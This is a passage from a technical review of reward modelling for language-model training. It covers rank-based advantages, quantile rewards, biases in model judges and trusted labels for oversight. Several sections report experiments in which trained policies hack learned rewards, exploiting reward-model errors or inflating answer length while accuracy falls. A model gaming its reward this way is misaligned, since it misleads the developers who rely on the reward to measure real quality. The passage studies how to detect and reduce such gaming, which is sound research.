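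These correlations appear to come from only six reward models, and they were weaker in other setups. With a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and the increase in true reward was 0.41, and it fell to 0.26 when the policy and the reward models started from the same kind of data. Variance consistently predicted the increase in the reward used for training better than the increase in true reward.

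The learned models' advantage was also temporary. In long enough training runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned model and sometimes fell, because the policy began to exploit the model's errors (reward hacking). Accurate reward models were more KL-efficient, meaning the policy reached a given true reward with less drift from its starting point. A developer who can run more training steps but wants little drift may therefore prefer the more accurate model, even though the policy improves more slowly with it.

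Razin and colleagues built the low-variance copy by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from those prompts. Their training method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt but doesn't rescale the differences. A method that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt would undo the shrinking almost completely. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast training, but this particular failure is easy to fix.

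Low variance is harder to fix in a learned reward model, where small gaps may be mostly noise. Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by a constant also amplifies noise in the gradient, and doing so didn't change their results in preliminary experiments. Of the four public reward models they tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but wasn't accurate enough to produce the highest true reward.

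A developer using a rank penalty should measure reward variance on the policy's own answers, because adopting the reference's ordering can raise accuracy without widening the gaps between those answers' rewards.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

Another response is to discard the size of the rewards during policy training. GRPO, a widely used training method, already discards part of it. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers and gives each one an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. The advantage is the answer's reward, standardised within the group in the same way as the scores in a scale-free rank penalty, so it still depends on the spacing of the rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, remove the spacing as well. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of answer $i$ in its group, with 1 for the best, its advantage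 is

$$A_i^{\text{GOPO}}=2-\frac{4\,(\rho(i)-1)}{G-1}$$

For five answers, the advantages are always 2, 1, 0, -1 and -2. The table compares the two methods on the reward model's scores and the judge's original scores, which rank the answers in the same order.

| Answer | Reward model's score | GRPO advantage | Judge's score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1.01 | 9.1 | 0.64 | 2 |
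| B | 0.9 | 0.71 | 8.7 | 0.49 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.18 | 8.6 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | -0.1 | -0.05 | 8.5 | 0.42 | -1 |
| E | -2.5 | -1.86 | 2.0 | -1.99 | -2 |

With the judge's scores, GRPO raises the probability of all four good answers and lowers E's. GOPO lowers the probability of D, although the judge rated it only 0.2 points below B. GOPO also separates D from C, which scored nearly the same, by as much as it separates D from E, which scored much lower.

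Whether this is a loss depends on how informative the gaps are. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models' orderings are more reliable than their gaps because the models learn from comparisons. They also argue that ranks usefully amplify small but reliable differences. But if the difference between C and D is noise, GOPO amplifies the noise. Repeated sampling will average some of it out, but the noise still makes each training step less precise.

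Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt. The tasks included general chat and summarising posts, and GPT-5 judged the results. At the end of training, with a sampling temperature of 0.5, GOPO's answers beat GRPO's in 50% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

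Some of this speed may come from larger advantages. With eight answers, the mean square of GOPO's advantages is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so they are about 1.31 times as large on average. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would have the same effect as weakening its KL penalty by about a quarter, and with some optimisers it would also make the steps larger. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO has larger gradients and drifts faster from the base policy, but they compare the methods after equal numbers of steps. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would help separate the effect of ranking from the effect of larger advantages.

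### Position among the base policy's answers

GOPO ranks an answer against others from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Quantile methods use a fixed standard instead: the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), define the reward as

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\{r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\}$$

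Any monotone transformation of $r$ leaves $q$ unchanged. The base policy now determines the spacing. The gap between B and D, for example, is the share of the base policy's answers that are B or C, however much higher the reward model scores B.

This spacing is exactly right for one common goal, which is to maximise the policy's win rate minus a KL penalty. The win rate is the chance that the policy's answer beats an answer from the base policy. It equals the average of $q$ over the policy's answers (with ties counted as half), so $q$ is the correct reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result. The ordering and the base policy together provide everything this goal requires, but the goal doesn't account for how much better one answer is than another.

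Quantiles also make the optimum easier to calculate. Without ties, $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, so the constant in the formula for the optimum is

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

QRPO can therefore calculate the ideal probability of each answer, relative to the base policy, and train toward it by ordinary regression. For small $\beta$, even the best answer becomes only about $1/\beta$ times as likely as before, which is 10 times at $\beta=0.1$. Raw rewards have no such limit. At the same $\beta$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000.

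Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $q$ by about $n\,q^{\,n-1}$. Training on the reward $\log q$ with $\beta=1/(n-1)$ has the same optimum, so a developer can train a policy to imitate best-of-n using only an ordering. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy would imitate the best of 11 answers.

Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on chat and coding with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared it with DPO and SimPO, which use only the order of two answers, and with REBEL, which also uses the size of the reward difference between them. The table shows the Llama model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

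| Training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |

The differences were smaller for the Mistral model, where QRPO scored 44.4% on the first dataset and tied with DPO and SimPO on the second. On programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

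These results required little information about the ordering. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference answer generated by the base policy, so the reward was 1 if the training answer scored at least as high and 0 otherwise. On UltraFeedback, it used three reference answers. Using more helped when the training answers also came from the base policy. The comparison with REBEL favours quantiles over raw gaps, but QRPO also learns from individual training answers instead of pairs, which could explain part of its advantage.

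Balashankar and colleagues also adapt the reward to how the developer will use the policy. If the developer plans to pick the best of several answers, the policy should produce some excellent answers, even if others are worse. If an attacker may keep sampling until a harmful answer appears, the worst answers matter more. Their method, InfAlign, applies a different transformation to the quantiles in each case. It raised win rates under these procedures by up to 3–8%. For ordinary sampling, the untransformed quantiles performed about as well as the best existing methods.

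### The same ordering with different spacing

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of ranks with standardised rewards. Its method is for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then uses a second model's score for the reasoning to order the answers within each group. It turns the ranks into advantages with GOPO's formula, except that tied answers share their average rank.

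The paper's main results compare GRPO trained on only the correctness reward with GOPO trained on only the reasoning score, so they can't isolate the effect of ranking. A separate experiment uses the same rewards for both methods. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Standardised | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% (GRPO) | 36.0% (GOPO) |
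| Reasoning score only | 36.4% (GRPO) | 37.1% (GOPO) |
| Correctness and reasoning score | 39.5% (GRPO, weighted sum) | 42.1% (G3PO) |

Ranking helped slightly with a learned score and hurt with a yes-or-no reward, where most answers tie. It helped most with the combined reward, where the gain was 2.6 points. Pronesti and colleagues attribute this gain to the strict priority of correctness, but the weighted sum in the table puts 80% of the weight on correctness and 20% on the reasoning score. By their derivation, any weight above 50% on correctness puts every correct answer first if the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. The two methods should then order the answers identically, so the gain must come from the spacing between rewards.

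When a group has four correct and four incorrect answers whose reasoning scores are all close to 0.7, standardising the weighted sum gives every correct answer an advantage of about 1 and every incorrect one about -1. G3PO gives the correct answers advantages of 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, and the incorrect ones advantages from -0.29 down to -2, so the reasoning score has much more influence. That influence was useful in this experiment, although the mathematics results come from a single training run per method.

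Giving a learned score more influence could also increase reward hacking. Pronesti and colleagues checked this by training for three times as long, comparing G3PO with GRPO on the unweighted sum of the rewards. With both methods the reasoning score rose while accuracy fell, by 0.5 points with G3PO and 1.6 with GRPO. Answers also became 1.9 times as long with G3PO and 2.4 times as long with GRPO. Ranking seems to have reduced reward hacking without preventing it.

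### Ties in a judge's scores

Suppose a learned judge gives eight answers the scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. GRPO and G3PO treat the six best answers alike, but GOPO's formula needs a separate rank for each, so it would give them advantages from 2 to -0.86 in an arbitrary order, raising the probability of some and lowering that of others. If all eight answers tie, the prompt provides no learning signal under GRPO or G3PO.

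Ties can also cause errors in QRPO, which counts a tie as a win. If a proposed program and all the base policy's programs fail every test, the proposed program gets a quantile of 1, and the formula above sets its target probability to about $1/\beta$ times its probability under the base policy. Estimating $Z$ directly from the tied quantiles, as Matrenok and colleagues suggest for rewards with few possible values, removes this error.

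In the study that also tested best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues measured how a judge's scoring format affects ties and training. The judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers used GRPO to train two small policies on the weighted total. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each from 0 to 10. A stronger model then graded the trained policies on medical and scientific questions.

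Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, 7 of 8 with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and 3 of 8 with the weaker one. The average gain with the stronger judge was about 1 point out of 100. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The gains with GPT-OSS-20B came despite less accurate judgments. In all four settings, its ratings matched the consensus of three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a policy learns from a reward. More distinct scores gave GRPO more differences to learn from, and apparently enough of those differences were real.

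Asking the judge to check all the criteria at once instead increased the share of tied pairs in 7 of 8 settings, and the resulting policy was better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. But ties don't fully explain the differences between policies. Policies usually improved most when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, even though the order had no consistent effect on ties.

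## Which errors a reference ordering passes on, and what it cannot say

A policy learns from its reward model's ordering, including any mistakes the reward model took from the reference. The rank penalty uses only the order of the reference's scores, so mistakes that don't change that order don't reach the policy.

### A scale error and an ordering error

Suppose the judge's scores for the five answers are correct, and two flawed judges distort them. One halves every score and adds 5 points. The other adds 0.2 points for every 100 words in the answer.

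| Answer | Words | Correct score | Compressed scores | Length-biased scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 9.1 | 9.55 | 9.4 |
| B | 250 | 8.7 | 9.35 | 9.2 |
| C | 200 | 8.6 | 9.30 | 9.0 |
| D | 500 | 8.5 | 9.25 | 9.5 |
| E | 400 | 2.0 | 6.00 | 2.8 |

The compressed scores are wrong by 1.31 points on average, but they put all ten pairs in the right order, so they produce the same penalty as the correct scores. The length-biased scores are wrong by 0.6 points on average, but they move D from fourth place to first. This reverses three pairs and lowers tau to 0.4, and the penalty then pushes the reward model toward all three mistakes. A developer who chose the reference with the smaller average error would therefore choose the length-biased scores, even though their ordering is worse.

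Whether a bias changes the order depends on how close the scores are. E, for example, gains 0.8 points for its length but still comes last. The penalty only compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge can be harsher on coding questions than on recipes without affecting it.

Weighting pairs by how consistently the judge orders them helps with near-ties but doesn't protect against a consistent bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured one position. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, the answer in the favoured position won 69% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a position bias but not a length bias, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap.

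Calibrated probabilities don't solve the problem either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Most of the biases tested mainly flipped low-confidence verdicts, just as the length bias in the example reorders only the four answers with similar scores.

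### Length and formatting bias in judges

People often prefer longer answers too, sometimes for good reason, so a judge's preference for length is an error only where it differs from trusted raters' preference. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. On average, the judges chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%.

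The excess was much larger when the lengths were very different. For overall quality, the excess was -0.2 percentage points when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also have different content, as Mikhailov and colleagues point out, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which neither answer should win. In some, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the content was the same but one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings, lists or bold text. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other.

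| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

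Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, some of them released in 2026. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They caution that they used only one set of judging instructions. The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so some of the 21 should have exceeded 0.011 by chance alone. The analysis may have pooled both presentation orders without reversing the length difference, which would cancel a real preference. The result is therefore weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

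Combining several judges may not remove such errors, because judges tend to make the same ones. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with each other more than with people (chance-corrected agreement of 0.46 versus 0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

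A simple way to reduce length bias is to leave out pairs in which one answer is at least twice as long as the other. In the example, this drops five of the ten pairs: the three that the length-biased judge reversed and two that it ordered correctly, A–E and C–E. To reduce formatting bias, the developer can convert every answer to plain text before the judge scores it, unless the formatting is part of what makes an answer good.

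### Choosing the penalty weight when the labels are suspect

Henderson's cross-validation raises the penalty weight only if the reference improves predictions of the model's own outcomes. That is the right test for patients, because the model should predict their survival. In AI oversight, a developer may want a trusted reference because the ordinary labels are wrong. Held-out labels from the same raters contain the same mistakes, so cross-validation gives the model a worse score for correcting them.

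Suppose 70% of raters choose a confident but wrong answer over a correct one, while the reference ranks the correct one higher. With the log-loss penalty, the reward model's predicted preference for the correct answer is $(0.3+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. The table shows how that prediction scores on two sets of new labels, one from the same raters and one from trusted experts who always choose the correct answer.

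| Penalty weight | Predicted preference for the correct answer | Log-loss, same raters | Log-loss, trusted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Cross-validation on the raters' labels would choose a penalty weight of zero. It might choose a positive weight if the reference helped on other pairs, where the labels were sound but scarce, but that weight might still not exceed the 0.4 needed to reverse this pair.

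A small set of trusted labels avoids the problem. The developer still fits the reward model at several penalty weights, but compares the fits on the trusted labels. The most useful pairs to label are those on which the raters and the reference disagree, because the penalty weight matters most there. Fifty such pairs are far too few to train a reward model, but they can be enough to choose the penalty weight. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the reference's accuracy is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a reference that is right on 70% of the disputed pairs from one that is right on half.

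The trusted labels must come from a source that doesn't share the raters' or the reference's errors. Experts with time to check the facts would be suitable, but another language model might not be, because model judges share many errors.

Without trusted labels, the developer can fix the weight $\lambda$ in advance. With the log-loss penalty, the reference ordering overrides rater majorities of up to 60% at a weight of 0.2 and up to 70% at 0.4. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means judging how far to trust the reference over the raters. This calculation doesn't apply to a saturating penalty, which has little effect on pairs that the reward model orders wrongly by a wide margin.

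A third possibility is to require a minimum level of agreement. If $\kappa$ is the share of concordant pairs and $c$ is the minimum, the developer minimises the loss on the human choices subject to $\kappa\ge c$. In practice, training can adjust the weight after each step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+a\,(c-\kappa)\}$$

where $a$ is a small step size. The weight rises while agreement is too low and falls once it exceeds the minimum, so the raters' labels can't switch the penalty off while agreement is below $c$.

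However, a minimum on average agreement may have no effect on the pairs where the raters and the reference disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, a reward model that always follows the raters already has a $\kappa$ of 0.9, so a minimum of 0.85 changes nothing. The developer should therefore apply the minimum only to the disputed pairs.

A high minimum agreement also limits how accurate the reward model can become. If the reference orders a share $q$ of the pairs correctly, a model that agrees with it on at least a share $c$ can be right on at most $q+1-c$ of them. With a reference that is 70% accurate and a minimum agreement of 95%, the model's accuracy can't exceed 75%. This matters most when the reference is weaker than the model it oversees.

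Trusted labels are the best option when the developer can get them, because they can show that the reference is wrong. A developer who uses a fixed weight or a minimum level of agreement instead has to assume that the reference is accurate enough to justify its influence.

### Answers the reference has never ranked

The penalty enforces agreement only on answers that the reference has ranked. As the policy changes, it produces new answers that the reward model has to generalise to. Rank agreement can drop sharply on these, as Hong and colleagues found with answers from unfamiliar language models.

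Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, show how an ordering error can do little harm on one set of answers and be a serious risk on another. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they gave the reward model the solutions without the problem, accuracy still reached 66.1%.

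When every solution attempts the right problem, a reward model can rank solutions almost as well without using the problem statement. But a policy in training could drift toward tidy solutions to a different problem, and a reward model whose scores depended only on the solution would rank them highly. The reward model that Xu and colleagues tested made some use of the problem, since its scores changed more when they altered the numbers in the problem than when they removed the problem.

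A judge's accuracy can depend as much on the mix of answers as on their novelty. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative one. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If the two accuracies were 65% and 52%, for example, the judges would have been right on about 88% of the pairs in which the more informative answer was better and only 16% of the others. A policy that learns to write informative but wrong answers would produce more and more pairs in which the more informative answer is wrong.

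The natural remedy is to rank fresh answers during training. At regular intervals, the developer samples answers from the current policy, uses the reference to rank them, and updates the reward model on both the new and old rankings. With 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each, a round requires 8,000 scores if the judge scores answers one at a time, or 56,000 comparisons if it compares every pair in both orders.

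The best evidence for fresh rankings is indirect. In Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, reward models ordered the policy's own answers more accurately when more of their training pairs came from that policy. Those answers came from the policy before training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer would have to repeat the ranking.

Fresh rankings can't correct the reference's own errors, and they may pass on more of them. The judges' excess preference for length was largest when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and policies trained on learned scores can drift toward longer answers. The developer should therefore also collect a few trusted labels on the new answers in each round.

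Some evidence suggests that a smaller reference can help a larger model. The reward model that Xu and colleagues used had about a fifth as many parameters as the model whose solutions it ranked. Most of the gain came from choosing among only four solutions, which already gave 66.2% accuracy. Picking among finished solutions is an easier test than training, though, because the larger model has no chance to learn the reference's weaknesses.

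### Why an ordering may not identify the best model

Even a reference ordering with no errors leaves out how much each improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall.

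No training algorithm that receives only the order of answers to each prompt can always select the most preferred model. Suppose model A is better on one prompt, model B is better on another, and the developer must choose between them. One person prefers A because they care more about the first prompt, while another prefers B because they care more about the second. Both people order the answers to each prompt identically, so their data is identical. The algorithm must then make the same choice for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

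More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the two people would agree on all of them. The theorem therefore also applies to a rank penalty, unless the model's own data contain information about the size of improvements.

An ordering would be enough if a model could give the best answer to every prompt, but real training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples while training a model with the order-only method DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

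Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these amounts and reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. CDPO, a variant of DPO, then uses squared error to fit the policy's implied reward gaps to the amounts, which makes it a form of score matching on a monetary scale.

In the most direct experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They judged each prompt separately and then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. Knowing the size of each preference helped, but the order alone was usually enough.

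A second experiment used an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. CDPO received the exact reward gaps, DPO received only their signs, and CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward. The test favoured CDPO, because people can't report gaps without error.

The third experiment trained on the amounts the annotators said they would pay, although no money changed hands. The table shows how often each method ranked the better answer higher in held-out pairs.

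| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

CDPO did better on the important pairs and worse on style, as expected from the argument. Its win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for DPO, so both models were still weak. The experiments changed both the loss and the data, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to the stated amounts.

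### When comparisons are better than ratings

Sorting people's ratings can produce an ordering with more errors than asking them to compare the items directly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this is because people don't compare two items by first scoring each one. In principle, ratings contain at least as much information as comparisons, since they can be sorted into an order, but the case for numerical feedback assumes that people can report useful numbers.

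Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* with seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The last two tasks have no right answer, so for those it gives the share of disagreements between workers.

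| Task | Direct comparisons | Numbers converted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Comparisons were more reliable in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. The advantage was small or absent for taglines and search results, the tasks most like rating a chatbot's answers. But experts who judged Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, so the advantage can extend to matters of taste.

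A comparison contains less information than an accurate number, so it has to be more reliable to be the better choice. Suppose people make $n$ judgments about $d$ items. If they rate each item equally often, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_c$, each item gets $n/d$ ratings and the average squared error per item is $\sigma_c^2d/n$. Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible error from comparisons with noise $\sigma$ also grows in proportion to $d/n$:

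$$b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac dn\ \le\ \text{error from comparisons}\ \le\ b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac dn$$

The constants $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on the noise and the range of true values, but not on the number of items or judgments. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends on how noisy each is, and collecting more data doesn't change which is better.

The theorem's constants are so far apart that it rarely settles the choice in practice. In the 2014 version, the constants are about 0.00002 and 10,000 when the true values lie between -1 and 1 and the noise is 1. Shah and colleagues suggest instead collecting a few judgments of both kinds on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

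They also estimated the true values in three of the tasks from the judgments of five workers at a time. Comparisons produced a better ordering than ratings in all three. For distances, for example, tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with ratings. Comparisons also gave more accurate values for distances and piano notes, but ratings were slightly more accurate for spelling mistakes.

### The assumption that divides them

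Shah and colleagues can recover numerical values from comparisons, while Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons don't determine the best model. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about people's mistakes. The statistical models that Shah and colleagues use, including Bradley-Terry, all assume a known relationship between the gap in value and the error rate, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often people make mistakes. In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, each comparison reveals only which answer is better. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) draws the same distinction between purely ordinal feedback and models in which repeated choices can reveal magnitudes.

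Bradley-Terry reward models rely on the first assumption. Whitfill and Slocum object that error rates measure how obvious an improvement is, which can differ greatly from its importance. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone may also choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements the same large reward gap.

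The assumption is more reasonable for the tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers confuse two circles because their areas are similar, so errors reflect the quantity the researchers want to estimate. With chatbot answers, a dangerous error can be harder to notice than a trivial one, so error rates may even make the trivial error look more serious.

The two results also come from different kinds of ratings. The Mechanical Turk workers rated items one at a time, whereas the annotators who stated an amount of money saw both answers and judged the difference between them. Judging differences may keep some of the reliability of comparisons while adding information about importance, but the Mechanical Turk experiments didn't test this.

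An ordering can be useful even if it doesn't identify the best choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes work on distortion, a measure of how much welfare a policy can lose because it learns from comparisons instead of the strength of people's preferences. Under suitable assumptions, comparisons guarantee an approximately good result.

A developer who uses a rank penalty could keep using comparisons to order the answers to each prompt, and ask people only how important each prompt is. Multiplying a medical prompt's terms in the loss by 100 would make reward model training put more weight on ordering that prompt's answers correctly. The developer would also have to apply the same weight during policy training to make the policy prioritize that prompt, because a better ordering doesn't by itself widen the reward gap between answers.
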